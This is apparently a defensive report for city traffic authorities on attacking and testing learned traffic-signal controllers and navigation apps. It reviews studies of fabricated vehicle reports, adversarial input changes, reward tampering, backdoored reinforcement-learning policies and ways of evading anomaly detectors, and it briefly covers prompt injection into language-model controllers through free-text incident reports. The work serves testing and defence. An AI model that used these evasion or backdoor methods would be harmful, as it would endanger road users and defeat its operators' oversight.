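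The collusion cut the group's average waiting time from 15.3 seconds to 1.2 and raised everyone else's from 25.3 seconds to 40.9. The paper's text gives this increase as 62.7 per cent, but the figures in its table work out at 61.7. The colluding vehicles made up six per cent of the total and were only trying to get through the lights faster. The earlier distinction between a driver who wants green lights and an attacker who wants a jam is therefore less useful when many drivers cheat at once.

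Training affected the cheats' waiting times more than other drivers'. When all 30 untrained cheating vehicles each claimed to be ten vehicles at every junction, their own waiting time fell to 2.0 seconds and everyone else's rose to 37.6 seconds. With trained cheats, everyone else waited 40.9 seconds, but the difference is small compared with the variation between the five groups of vehicles tested, which had a standard deviation of about 13 seconds. Qu and colleagues suggest updating the controller's policy often as one defence, because attackers would need a long time to learn how to exploit it. That defence is weaker against drivers who always claim the maximum, because they don't need to learn anything.

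Qu and colleagues assume that a vehicle can hold several certificates and so pass as several vehicles. Issuing certificates more strictly would make that harder, but it would not help with cooperative perception, in which a vehicle also reports other vehicles that its sensors have detected. Because one accepted vehicle can legitimately report a whole queue, a dishonest one can invent a queue. Li, Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, trained an attacker that fabricated one vehicle and the other vehicles it had supposedly detected. The attack raised average delay by 62.5 per cent at a junction with a learned controller.

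In the poster by Li and colleagues, the target policy received vehicle numbers and speeds for each stretch of road, the current phase and how long it had lasted, and chose whether to hold the phase or move to the next. Although the attack was black-box, the attacker received the same information as the controller, which is much more than someone standing at the roadside would know. The three Purdue University researchers label the paper as work in progress, so the 62.5 per cent figure may change.

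### The Cologne experiment

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, gave their attacker much less information. They have submitted the preprint to the IEEE, an engineering body, for possible publication. The study simulates a junction in Cologne, with traffic that other researchers had calibrated for testing learned controllers.

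The junction has four approaches, each with two signal-controlled incoming lanes. Every ten seconds, the learned controller receives the queue length in each lane and the waiting time of the first vehicle in that queue, then chooses one of eight phases. If the phase changes, three of the ten seconds are yellow. Training rewarded the controller for reducing waiting and queues, and the researchers turned off learning once the attack began.

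The attacker can observe one approach and the current signal phase. She has no access to the controller's parameters or to reports from the other three approaches. She can add vehicles to the reported queues on her own approach, but cannot erase real ones or change reported waiting times. She trains a substitute for the controller on this limited view and uses it to decide what to report. The substitute predicts the controller's choice correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for one trained on all four approaches.

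The researchers ran each attack with eight traffic seeds, which are random versions of the same demand. Average waiting time was 5.3 seconds without an attack. It rose to 15.4 seconds when the attacker could add up to 10 fabricated vehicles per lane, and to 27.2 seconds with up to 20. The averages were about the same, at 16.7 and 26.7 seconds, when the attacker could observe every approach.

The limit applies to each of two lanes, so the larger attack can involve 40 fabricated vehicles. The discussion refers to "a single compromised vehicle", but in describing the attacker, the researchers say they do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could pass as that many. The attacker needs either several accepted identities or control of a device that reports the total for the whole approach. Anyone applying the result to a real junction needs to check whether its equipment would accept false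 reports made in either way.

#### How serving one approach starves the others

When vehicle reports are accurate, the reported queue shrinks during its green and the controller moves on. The attacker prevents this by adding the fabricated queue again at every decision. The controller still receives a report of a long queue after all the real cars have left, so it keeps choosing phases that serve that approach.

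The attacker's approach had green 46 per cent of the time before the attack, 66 per cent under the smaller attack and 72 per cent under the larger. The signals also changed less often, so yellow's share of the time fell from 25 per cent to 16 per cent under the smaller attack and 13 per cent under the larger. If all these are shares of total time, the share left for phases that serve only other approaches fell from 29 per cent to 18 per cent under the smaller attack and to 15 per cent, almost half the original share, under the larger. A lane's capacity falls in proportion to its green share.

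With the smaller attack, waiting time on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. (The 5.3-second average is higher than either normal figure because it includes every vehicle in the simulated network.) Other drivers in the attacker's queue would notice nothing wrong. The other approaches still got some green time, probably because their real queues and waiting times kept growing in the reports until they outweighed the fabricated queue.

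The larger attack added 18 seconds to the average wait both when traffic was 20 per cent below normal and when it was 20 per cent above. The wait rose from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds in the lighter traffic, about seven times as long, and from 8.3 to 26.3 seconds in the heavier traffic, about three times as long. A test report should give the increase in seconds as well as the percentage, because a percentage alone can make an attack on a quiet junction look much worse than an equal attack on a busy one.

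### Is the channel or the policy at fault?

Saleh and colleagues conclude that the weakness is the channel that carries reports to the controller, "not the policy itself". Their best evidence comes from attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

| Attacker | What the attacker uses | Average waiting time, up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
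| Random inflation | Nothing | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Constant maximum | Nothing | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Trained, one approach | Reports from one approach, current phase | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Trained, all approaches | All reports, current phase | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |

Always adding the maximum number of false vehicles did at least as much harm as a trained attack. In a separate comparison with ten seeds and up to ten false vehicles per lane, what an attacker could change mattered far more than whether the attacker knew the controller's parameters. When attackers could only add vehicles to one approach, one with the parameters raised average waiting to 17.0 seconds and a trained attacker without them raised it to 16.4, a difference that could easily be chance. When the attacker with the parameters could raise or lower every number, waiting reached 56.4 seconds.

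Knowledge added so little because an attacker who can only add vehicles to one approach, and wants the controller to favour that approach, can do no better than add as many as possible. Random inflation may have had a weaker effect mostly because it added fewer vehicles. If the random numbers averaged half the maximum, random inflation of up to 20 vehicles would add about ten per lane, and its result of 16.2 seconds is close to the 17.5 seconds for a constant ten. Training did let the attacker falsify fewer decisions, about 77 per cent instead of all. Another method falsified only about 4 per cent, at moments when the substitute model's options were nearly tied, and had no measurable effect.

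In Monaco, too, the simple exaggeration harmed other drivers nearly as much as the trained one. False reports also made both hand-written rules perform worse, so the vulnerability does not come from reinforcement learning.

But none of this rules out the policy as a cause of the congestion. The white-box comparison tests whether an attacker gains by knowing the policy, not whether a different policy would be less affected by the same false reports. Testing that requires keeping the reports the same and changing the policy.

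Chen and colleagues came close to doing that with I-SIG. When every vehicle sent reports, changing the planning from two stages to five cut the average increase in delay from 68.1 to 11.5 per cent, with the same channel and the same attacker power to falsify one vehicle. The attacker still chose the worst report for each version, so the improvement came from the control rule rather than from outdated attack tactics.

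The Cologne experiment also provides some evidence. The researchers trained five more controllers in the same way, changing only the random starting point. With up to ten false vehicles per lane, average waiting under attack ranged from 10.0 to 13.3 seconds across the five, compared with 15.4 seconds for the controller they studied in detail. Every controller got worse, which Saleh and colleagues take as support for attributing the harm to the channel. The results also show that policies with the same design and training can differ noticeably in how much an attack affects them. However, the preprint's list of limitations states that all results come from one trained controller and leaves the check on others to later work. The five-controller result needs caution until a revised version resolves this contradiction.

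A fixed-time plan is completely unaffected by false reports, but in this experiment it caused longer waits (38.9 seconds) than the learned controller did under any attack that could only add vehicles.

So the conclusion is half right. This kind of attack needs false reports, so the policy's response to them would not matter if an owner could block them all. Nobody can guarantee that for a system that accepts messages from strangers, and the policy determines how much harm the remaining false reports do. Securing the reports should come first because it helps under any policy. White-box access had only a weak effect, so keeping the controller's parameters secret gives almost no protection against someone who can inflate a queue.

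The Cologne figures are a much less certain guide to what would happen elsewhere, because they come from one junction and one controller design. That controller relied entirely on vehicle reports, whereas most junctions also have loops or cameras. The researchers tested no defences, so their results do not show how much of the harm would remain if the controller checked reports against detector data or rejected a queue that grew impossibly fast.

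### What a defender's test should include

An owner can run most of the necessary tests in the supplier's traffic simulator, with no risk to real traffic. The test needs separate records of where the simulated vehicles are and what the controller receives. The tester should add fabricated vehicles only to the second record and calculate all delays from the first. Otherwise, the fabricated vehicles will hold up the simulated ones and inflate the measured delay.

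The first test should be constant exaggeration, because it is easy and did as much harm as anything else an outsider could do in Cologne. The tester adds the same number of vehicles to one approach for the whole run, then repeats this for each approach and for several numbers, up to the most that would fit on the road. In the Cologne experiment with up to ten vehicles per lane, constant exaggeration added 12.2 seconds to the average waiting time and random exaggeration added 4.5, so a supplier who tested only with random exaggeration would have found little more than a third of the harm.

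A single late arrival triggered the flaw in I-SIG's default setting, so tests that only inflated queues would not have exposed it. The tests should include false reports of one vehicle arriving long after the others and of one stopped far from the junction. If the controller uses averages, they should also include moving vehicles that raise the vehicle count without adding waiting time. If it accepts cooperative perception, they should include one vehicle that reports many others.

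The tester has to use the exact settings the city will use, including how far ahead the system plans. The share of vehicles that send reports should match today's traffic, with further runs at the shares expected over the system's life. Each run should last at least an hour, since I-SIG's worst jam took 19 minutes to start. Repeating the test with several traffic seeds and levels of demand will show whether a result was luck. The supplier should repeat the tests after every update, because retraining produces a new policy.

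The tester should record the waiting time, green share and longest queue on each approach, because the average waiting time for the whole junction is not enough to judge the result. The owner should set the pass mark before seeing any of these figures. Suppose each main-road lane at Mill Cross has the same length and traffic as the lane in the earlier capacity example, which needed green for at least a third of the time. If a false queue on the side road cuts the main road's green share from 0.40 to 0.30, each lane would fill in less than half an hour, so the controller fails the test even if the average still looks acceptable.

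A white-box test is worth adding if the supplier will provide the parameters. It should cover changes in both directions as well as additions. An outsider could not make such changes, but an intruder who controls the roadside computer could. The 56.4 seconds in Cologne shows how much more harm that access might allow. The test would probably still miss a backdoor, because the test data are unlikely to contain the pattern that triggers it.

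The owner should then repeat the most harmful runs with the junction's plausibility checks and timing limits switched on. The simulated attacker should know these protections and try to stay just within them. For example, if the checks reject any queue that grows by more than five vehicles in ten seconds, the tester should add four in that time.

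## Check the learned policy and its training for tampering

A learned policy has weaknesses beyond its exposure to false vehicle reports because it is a neural network with thousands of parameters, which nobody can read line by line as they could read I-SIG's planning rule. Small, carefully chosen changes to its inputs can make it pick a different phase. An attacker can also corrupt the reward it learns from or plant a backdoor during training.

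*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 86 studies, distinguishes training-time attacks, in which the attacker can alter what the system learns, from test-time attacks, in which the attacker can act only against a system that has finished learning. Crafted input changes are usually test-time attacks. Reward corruption and backdoors are introduced during training, so the damage may be complete before the equipment reaches the roadside.

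### Small input changes that flip the phase

The network scores each phase, and the controller picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the main road's phase scores 5.0 and the side road's scores 4.9. An attacker who knows how each of 32 inputs affects the scores can shift them all in the harmful direction, each by too little to look wrong. If each shift moves the scores by only 0.005 relative to each other, together they move them by 0.16, which is enough to overcome the main road's 0.1 lead and give the side road the green.

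*Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Haydari, Zhang and Chuah, 2021) tested two such attacks in simulation. A chapter on the study in Haydari's doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Secure Intelligent Transportation Services* (2024), describes one learned controller at a single junction and four cooperating controllers on a two-by-two grid. The controllers received the number of vehicles and the average speed in each lane, 32 numbers in all at the single junction, and chose among four signal phases.

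One attack changed every input slightly, and the other changed only the inputs that most influenced the decision. In the black-box versions, the attacker trained a separate controller on slightly different traffic and used it to work out the changes. That controller had the same number of layers as the real one, so the attacker still knew something about the design.

| Attack | Attacker has the parameters | Total waiting time, single junction | Total waiting time, four junctions |
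|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes to every input | Yes | almost 10 times normal | almost 6 times |
| Tiny changes to every input | No | about 9 times | about 6 times |
| Changes to selected inputs | Yes | almost 10 times | almost 6 times |
| Changes to selected inputs | No | about 5 times | about 3 times |

Every attack made waits longer than under a fixed-time plan. An attacker who knew the parameters did about the same harm as one who didn't with the first attack, but roughly twice as much with the second. In Cologne, this knowledge added little to an attack that could only add vehicles.

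"Black-box" describes what the attacker knows, not what the attacker can change. Haydari assumes that the attacker in the first attack has access to the channel that feeds the network. The attack probably could not work without it, because a false report changes a count by a whole vehicle and these changes were probably much smaller. The attacker would need to be inside the roadside computer or the supplier's software, where cruder attacks are easier, so the main reason to make tiny changes is to avoid detection. The tenfold increase is therefore a reason to secure that computer, but it is a poor guide to what an outsider could do by sending false reports over the radio.

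The second attack could be more realistic, because Haydari suggests that hijacked or fabricated vehicles could deliver the changes. How realistic it is depends on how many inputs have to change. *Improving Security and User Privacy in Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers (TSC)* (Haydari, Zhang and Chuah, 2022), the project's final report, puts the minimum at 40 per cent, which at the single junction means 13 of the 32 numbers, spread over at least seven lanes. A caption in the thesis instead gives 10 per cent for the single junction, or about three numbers, which a few fabricated vehicles might be able to change. Fabricated vehicles could not produce the attack if it needed any count to fall.

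The attacks lasted five simulated hours. Waiting returned to normal as soon as the second attack ended, but took another four or five simulated hours to do so after the first. A policy that has stopped learning should recover once its inputs are accurate again and the leftover queues have cleared. The delay after the first attack suggests that the controller was still learning and had learned from the false inputs, although the thesis doesn't explain the delay.

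### Haydari's detector

The defence in the same study watches the inputs and leaves the policy alone. It first collects readings from normal traffic, then measures how unusual each new reading is in three ways:

- how far it lies from the most similar normal readings;
- how much of it is lost when a statistical summary reduces it to a few underlying patterns;
- how badly a neural network trained on normal readings reproduces it.

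For each measure, the detector calculates *p*, the fraction of normal readings that were more unusual, and scores the reading as log(*α*/*p*), where *α* is a chosen cut-off. With *α* at 5 per cent, a reading more unusual than 99 per cent of normal readings scores log 5, or about +1.6. A typical reading, more unusual than half of them, scores log 0.1, or about −2.3. The detector averages the three scores and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. If the alarm threshold is 8, five readings in a row with an average score of +1.6 trigger the alarm, but a typical reading after a single odd one returns the total to zero.

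Haydari measures detection by the area under a curve, which is the chance that the detector ranks an attacked example above a normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The combined detector scored 0.990 and 0.999 against the two attacks at the single junction, and 0.964 and 0.998 on the grid. The tiny changes were harder to detect in both places. The detector raised the alarm within ten readings in every case except tiny changes on the grid. For a controller that decides every ten seconds, that is under two minutes, which is probably soon enough to stop a long queue from forming.

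The thesis also claims an average "detection performance" of 98 per cent. This appears to be the average of those four scores, and a buyer shouldn't take it to mean that the detector catches 98 attacks out of 100. The share it catches depends on the threshold the owner sets, and lowering the threshold to catch more attacks also causes more false alarms. Combining three measures helped only slightly, scoring at most 0.009 higher than the best single measure.

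At the single junction, the detector learned what was normal from one simulated hour. A real street has school holidays, roadworks and football matches, which would all look unusual to such a detector. The tests used only the white-box attacks, and the attacker did not try to evade the detector. Haydari proposes switching to another controller after an alarm, such as one that compares queues before and after the junction, but did not test the switch. That controller could also fail if it relied on the same false counts.

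An attacker might also interfere only rarely to avoid detection. Saleh and colleagues list an attack by Ren and colleagues (2024) that targets a group of learned controllers in critical states, the moments when interference should do the most harm. Haydari's running total could be weak against this, because typical readings between two false ones pull it back towards zero. However, falsifying only near-tied decisions had no measurable effect in Cologne, so a rare attack has to be well timed. Saleh and colleagues class the critical-state attack as not realizable, because it alters the controller's internal state. It also requires information from more than one approach, though not the policy's parameters. Someone inside a city's central system might have the access and information needed, which a driver would lack.

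### Corrupting the reward

Suppose a controller learns from the delay-based reward described earlier. Giving the main road green delays ten side-road vehicles by 30 seconds each, for a reward of −1. Giving the side road green delays 20 main-road vehicles by the same amount, for a reward of −2, so the controller learns to favour the main road.

Suppose someone changes the formula so that main-road delay counts for only a third as much. The second choice then earns −0.67, and training pushes the policy towards the side road. Once installed, the policy receives accurate counts and acts as it was trained to, so an input detector such as Haydari's would not detect the tampering.

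Ren and colleagues also attacked the reward of a learned signal controller. Saleh and colleagues class this attack as not realizable too, which is fair if the attacker is an outsider at the roadside. The training computer normally calculates the reward from the simulator's own data, so only the supplier's engineers, or someone who has taken over their accounts, could alter it. Few people have that access, but insiders caused the Los Angeles jam in 2006, and an honest mistake in the reward formula would have the same effect as sabotage.

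Reward corruption becomes much easier if the controller keeps learning after it is deployed. It then has to calculate rewards from measured traffic, which an attacker can distort with false vehicle reports without touching the training code. A few hours of false reports could leave the policy worse even after they stop, as may have happened in Haydari's experiment. A buyer should ask whether the controller stops learning once it is deployed. If it doesn't, the live data need the same protection as the training data.

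A corrupted reward is probably the easiest of the three weaknesses to find, because it changes how the controller behaves in ordinary traffic. The owner can run the policy in a simulator and measure delay on each approach with their own formula. The supplier's reward total isn't enough, since it may contain the same corruption.

### Backdoors that ordinary traffic can set off

A backdoored policy behaves normally until it meets its trigger. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in a controller meant to smooth traffic by setting the speed of one driverless car on a simulated 230-metre ring road with 21 vehicles. Human drivers on such a ring tend to overreact to small changes in speed, which creates stop-and-go waves. Without the backdoor, the driverless car removed the waves in about 50 seconds.

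The researchers retrained the controller on 80,000 genuine examples and 800 malicious ones. The trigger was a combination of speeds and spacing that could plausibly occur in traffic, so the driver ahead of the driverless car could create it by driving in a certain way. When this happened, the driverless car braked and then sped up again, and stop-and-go waves returned about 25 seconds later. Some vehicles stopped completely. In the same situation, the original controller would have accelerated gently and caused no congestion.

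The backdoor barely affected performance when the trigger was absent. The largest loss of reward was 1 per cent, and in one comparison the average was 468.2 with the backdoor and 469.2 without it. A buyer who judged the two controllers by this performance would have no reason to reject the backdoored one.

Wang and colleagues also tried two methods of finding backdoors, both from 2018. One looks for training examples that produce statistically unusual activity inside the network, and the other checks whether that activity falls into two separate groups. Neither could separate the malicious examples from the genuine ones. The second method scores how well the data split into two groups, and the poisoned data scored 0.75 against 0.74 for the genuine data. Both methods had access to the malicious examples, which a buyer who receives only the finished policy would not have. Newer methods may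 do better, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on a supplier's "backdoor scan" than against scanning at all.

The paper's best-known figure, 20 successes in 20 runs, is for an attack that made the driverless car crash into the car in front. The evidence for the deliberate congestion attack is thinner, because the paper shows a run on the single-lane ring but gives no success rate. On a two-lane ring, the researchers tested only the crash attack, which stopped one lane and caused stop-and-go waves in the other.

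A backdoor in a signal controller would manipulate green time. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023), which claims to present the first such attack on signals, uses a special way of driving as the trigger. Once a driver activates the backdoor, the controller considers only that vehicle's waiting time. The paper reports that the attack works and has a negligible effect on normal operation.

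This backdoor gives one driver a green light and delays others as a side effect. If the controller returns to normal once the car has passed, causing a jam would require repeated triggers or a vehicle that stays at the junction. But an attacker could presumably train the same kind of backdoor with a reward for a different aim, such as holding a busy approach on red.

An attacker needs access to the training data or the policy to plant a backdoor, but triggering it may require only a car. Different people could carry out the two steps years apart. Few people have the access needed to plant a backdoor, so this attack is much less likely than false reports or a stolen login. It becomes more plausible when a supplier uses a subcontractor's training data, starts from a policy that someone else trained, or sends the same update to many cities.

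### When the controller is a language model

Researchers have also proposed using language models, the technology behind chatbots, to control signals. The model receives a written description of the queues and outputs a signal phase. All three weaknesses can carry over, but the buyer has even less chance of checking the training, because another company usually trained the underlying model on a vast amount of text. The signal supplier may have carried out only the final stage of training.

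If the description includes free text, such as an incident report from a member of the public, an attacker could also write an instruction into it, and the model might follow it. A supplier can reduce this risk by giving the model only numbers in a fixed form and rejecting any answer that isn't a permitted phase, but the model could still choose a permitted phase that serves an empty road. These points follow from how language models work, not from an experiment on traffic, so a buyer should ask for test results on the exact model and input wording. If the model runs on another company's servers, the buyer also needs to know whether that company can replace the model without notice.

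### What to check before accepting a policy

At Mill Cross, where the supplier retrains the policy once a year, the city should ask these questions about every new version.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the policy come from? | A record of who trained it, from which starting model, with which simulator, reward formula and software version | That everyone on the record was honest |
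| Where did the training data come from? | The original traffic counts, a list of later changes, and a comparison with counts the city collected itself | That a small number of malicious examples is absent |
| Who can update it? | Named accounts, approval by a second person, and a log that the supplier cannot edit | That nobody has stolen both accounts |
| Are updates signed? | A demonstration that the controller rejects an unsigned, altered or outdated file | That the policy was sound when the supplier signed it |
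| Does it keep learning after release? | A setting that the city can inspect, and a regular comparison between the running policy and the approved copy | That the approved copy has no backdoor |

A digital signature shows that a file was signed with the supplier's key and has not changed since. If an attacker plants a backdoor before signing, the backdoored file will still pass the signature check. The supplier should therefore keep the key away from the computers used for training and require a person to approve each release. The city should keep its own copy of each approved version so that it can go back if an update causes trouble.

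The city should next test the policy's behaviour, first by feeding the same recorded traffic to the old and new policies and examining every decision where they differ. Retraining will change some decisions for innocent reasons, so the city should concentrate on differences that take a lot of green time from a busy approach. It should again compare each approach separately as well as the average.

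The tester should then change the inputs slightly, for instance by adding or removing one vehicle, and count how often the chosen phase changes. Random changes show how well the policy handles ordinary sensor errors. The supplier can also use the policy's parameters to search for the worst small change, as Haydari's attacker did. A policy that often switches the green light from a busy road to an empty one because of a single vehicle should be reworked, perhaps including training to make it less sensitive.

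To look for backdoors, the tester can have individual vehicles approach slowly, stop well short of the line, change lanes late or leave unusual gaps. Another useful test, based on the 2023 attack, is to remove one vehicle from a simulation and measure how much the green times change. Removing one car out of 30 should rarely change which traffic gets the next several greens, unless that car has a legitimate priority request.

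For an important junction, the city could pay a second team to train a comparison policy from independently collected data. The comparison policy wouldn't contain a backdoor planted by the first supplier, so large disagreements between the two policies would be worth investigating. Training a second policy is expensive, and both teams could still use the same contaminated simulator or starting model.

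None of these tests can prove that a policy has no backdoor. The Cologne controller receives 16 numbers. If each had only ten possible values, there would be 10 million billion combinations, and a computer testing a million a second would need more than 300 years to try them all, so testers have to take samples. If a policy runs for 3,000 simulated hours without a serious failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one hour in 1,000 of similar traffic. This is useful evidence about accidental failures, but it is almost no evidence about a trigger that never occurs by chance, because an attacker would create that situation on purpose.

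## Check navigation and dispatch systems for false traffic and false orders

False traffic data and false taxi orders can cause a jam even if every signal on the route has accurate inputs and a sound policy. The cars in the jam are real, so the city's detectors will count them accurately and won't show that false data or orders sent them there.

### How a false jam moves real cars

*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) explains that the navigation apps Google Maps and Waze infer traffic speed from the positions of users' phones. They calculate a phone's speed by dividing the distance between two positions by the time between them. They match that speed to a road, combine it with the speeds of other phones there, and estimate how long the road takes to drive. They then add up the times along each possible route and recommend the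 quickest.

If false readings make a clear main road look jammed, the service recommends another route. The drivers who follow that advice may end up on a road with much less room. Planners often estimate the resulting delay with a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, which Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) also use in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*:

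W = f(1 + b(n/c)^p)

W is the travel time on a road, f is the travel time when the road is empty, n is the number of vehicles using the road, and c is the road's capacity over the same period. The parameter b sets how much longer the trip takes when the road is at capacity, and p sets how sharply the delay grows beyond that. With the usual values of b = 0.15 and p = 4, a trip takes 15 per cent longer on a road at capacity than on an empty one, and 240 per cent longer on a road at twice its capacity.

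Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour can choose between two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 1,000 vehicles an hour. Route B takes 12 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 500. With accurate data, about 1,075 vehicles take A and 125 take B. Both routes then take about 12 minutes, so no driver would save time by switching.

Suppose false data makes A look jammed, so 1,000 vehicles take B. Route B then takes 12 × (1 + 0.15 × 2^4) = 40.8 minutes, while the 200 vehicles still on A take 10 minutes. The average is about 36 minutes, three times as long as before, although neither road has lost any capacity. On a real road the delay could be worse, because B cannot pass 1,000 vehicles in an hour and the excess would queue.

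Accurate data about B limits the damage. As B fills, phones in the cars there move more slowly, so its displayed travel time rises. If the false data shows 20 minutes for A, the service stops recommending B over A once B also takes 20 minutes, which happens at about 726 vehicles. The average trip then takes about 16 minutes. To keep 1,000 vehicles on B, the false data would have to show A taking at least 41 minutes, and a false jam that severe is easier to notice. But estimates lag behind the traffic, so the service may send too many drivers to B before its displayed travel time reflects the delay.

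### The phones in the handcart

*Google Maps Hacks* (Simon Weckert, 2020) describes the best-known false traffic jam, an art project in which Weckert pulled 99 phones through the streets in a handcart and turned a green street red on Google Maps. He got the idea at a May Day demonstration in Berlin, where the app showed a huge jam on a street full of people on foot. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) reports that he spent more than a year finding enough phones to borrow or rent for one day, each with its own account and SIM card. Others later repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

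In the 99-phone demonstration, the false jam appeared on the map only while the cart was moving and the street was otherwise empty, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). If one vehicle drove past at normal speed, the map showed normal traffic again. The trick therefore worked where there were fewest drivers to mislead, but it could still do harm by steering drivers away from an empty street that would have relieved a busy road nearby.

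Weckert says that turning a street red on the map sends real cars along another route. The service is meant to route drivers around congestion, but the published accounts describe only the colours on the map and give no count of diverted drivers.

A Google spokesperson told CarAdvice that the company combined traffic data from many sources. In some countries, including Egypt and India, it could already tell a motorcycle from a car, but the spokesperson joked that it had not yet "quite cracked traveling by wagon". The spokesperson said that creative uses like this helped Google improve its maps, but mentioned no specific fix. CarAdvice dates the performance to 2019, so it is weak evidence of what Google Maps would accept in 2026.

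### Fabricated vehicles in Waze

Weckert needed a real phone for every false vehicle. Several years earlier, Wang and colleagues had shown that software could imitate the phones, so one person could run many false vehicles. They tested this on Waze on remote roads, mostly between 3 and 5 a.m., and stopped whenever a real user came near.

One slow fake vehicle always produced a jam on the Waze map when the road had no real Waze users. This happened on three roads in Texas and 18 more in five other US states and British Columbia. The false jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past, but disappeared within two to five minutes once the measured speed returned to normal.

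Real users made the deception harder, because the fake vehicles had to outnumber them. Waze gave extra weight to the larger group when it estimated speed, so a few fake vehicles among many real ones had little effect, but a fake majority shifted the estimate more than it would have in a plain average. A busy road is therefore better protected than a quiet one, provided the service can stop one person from simulating many vehicles. Even a successful fake jam did not always divert drivers, because Waze changed a route only when it estimated that the detour would be quicker.

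Google Maps, which used some of Waze's data, did not show the false jams, but it did show false reports of accidents and roadworks after about two minutes, with no verification. Anyone assessing a navigation service should therefore test measured speeds and user reports separately, because a service may check one much more carefully than the other.

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence in which the service occasionally asks two nearby phones to confirm that they are physically close. Over time, these confirmations link most real phones into a large network. Fabricated vehicles can't meet a stranger's phone, so they connect to this network only through the few real phones that the attacker owns. The service can then start from a few trusted locations and look for large groups with very few outside links. The researchers tested the defence in large simulations, not in the live app.

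This defence would do less against Weckert, whose phones were real and could have confirmed their positions with the phones of passers-by. A simpler check of the spacing between phones might have worked. At 7 metres per vehicle, 99 queuing cars would fill almost 700 metres of a lane, but his phones were all in one cart.

The Waze experiments are more than a decade old, so the app's exact behaviour may have changed. The underlying problem remains, because a service that relies on reports from the public's phones still has to determine which ones are genuine.

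### False travel times across a network

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks*, Eghtesad, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the most harm that false travel times could do to a whole network. They simulated a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 one-way links. The attacker could add false delay to any link, up to a fixed total at each step. At every junction, each driver took the route that looked quickest in the falsified data.

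The researchers trained the attacker with reinforcement learning. They divided the network into four areas. One program split the false delay among the areas, and another in each area spread that area's share over individual roads. The trained attack increased total travel time by 50 per cent. It did 10 to 50 per cent better than the simpler methods, depending on how much false delay the researchers allowed.

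This is a stress test rather than a forecast, since the attacker knew every vehicle's position and destination and could alter the travel time on any road. An outsider with a few phones has neither power and could not carry out the attack, but someone with access to the navigation company's systems might. Training finds only an approximate optimum, so an even worse attack may exist under the same rules.

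Some of the simpler attacks reduced total travel time. This can happen because drivers who each choose their own quickest route do not necessarily minimize total travel time. A false jam may divert some of them from an overcrowded road and speed up the trip for everyone who remains. A tester should therefore measure real travel times rather than assume that every successful deception causes congestion.

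### How many drivers follow the app?

Eghtesad and colleagues assumed that every driver followed the falsified times. The two-route example shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Suppose route A looks so slow that every driver who follows the app takes route B, while the rest keep to their usual route.

| Share of A's drivers who switch to B | Vehicles on B | Time on A | Time on B | Average time |
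|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 12.0 min | 12.0 min | 12.0 min |
| 25% | 394 | 10.6 min | 12.7 min | 11.3 min |
| 50% | 663 | 10.1 min | 17.6 min | 14.2 min |
| 75% | 931 | 10.0 min | 33.6 min | 28.3 min |
| 100% | 1,200 | – | 71.7 min | 71.7 min |

When a quarter of A's drivers switch to B, the average trip gets shorter. The false data causes overall harm only once about 37 per cent switch, and the delay then rises steeply. Sending 1,000 vehicles to B, as in the first example, would require about four in five of A's drivers to follow the false advice.

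The share of drivers who switch routes depends on how many use the affected app as well as how many trust it. If 60 per cent of drivers use a navigation app, half of those use the affected service and 80 per cent of that group accept a new route, only 24 per cent of all drivers will switch. An attacker who completely deceives one company's app may therefore have little effect on traffic. The same deception would do more harm where most drivers use that company's app, or where several companies buy the same traffic data.

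Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, asked people how they would react to false warnings. They showed 3,301 people a text message that reported an accident and asked drivers to use another route, and 89 per cent rated their likelihood of following it at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Among 1,000 people shown a road-closed sign, 97 per cent gave a rating in that range, compared with 50 per cent of another 1,000 shown a text about a one-day sale at a shop.

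These answers are not compliance rates. Someone who chooses 6 may still ignore the message, and a person filling in an online survey doesn't have the passengers, deadline or knowledge of a better street that might sway a driver. Because people may overstate what they would do, Waniek and colleagues simulated several compliance rates instead of relying on the survey.

The simulation covered a day of traffic in Chicago, with more than five million trips. Drivers received false warnings to avoid ten road links for the whole day. When a quarter of drivers complied, about 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer. When three quarters complied, about 29,300 trips did, which was about 27 times as many but still less than 0.6 per cent of all trips.

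At 50 per cent compliance, 9.28 per cent of drivers had slower trips, but 7.33 per cent had faster ones. When the researchers chose the ten links at random, 5.49 per cent had slower trips and 5.57 per cent had faster ones. An attacker who knows the road network can therefore do more harm than one who picks streets at random. However, Waniek and colleagues also proved that finding the most harmful set of roads belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general.

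The simulated drivers took the shortest route by distance and did not change it when a new jam formed. A live navigation service would redirect some of them, so the simulation may overstate the longest delays. The false warnings also went uncorrected for 24 hours, which is unlikely if drivers can see and report that the road is clear.

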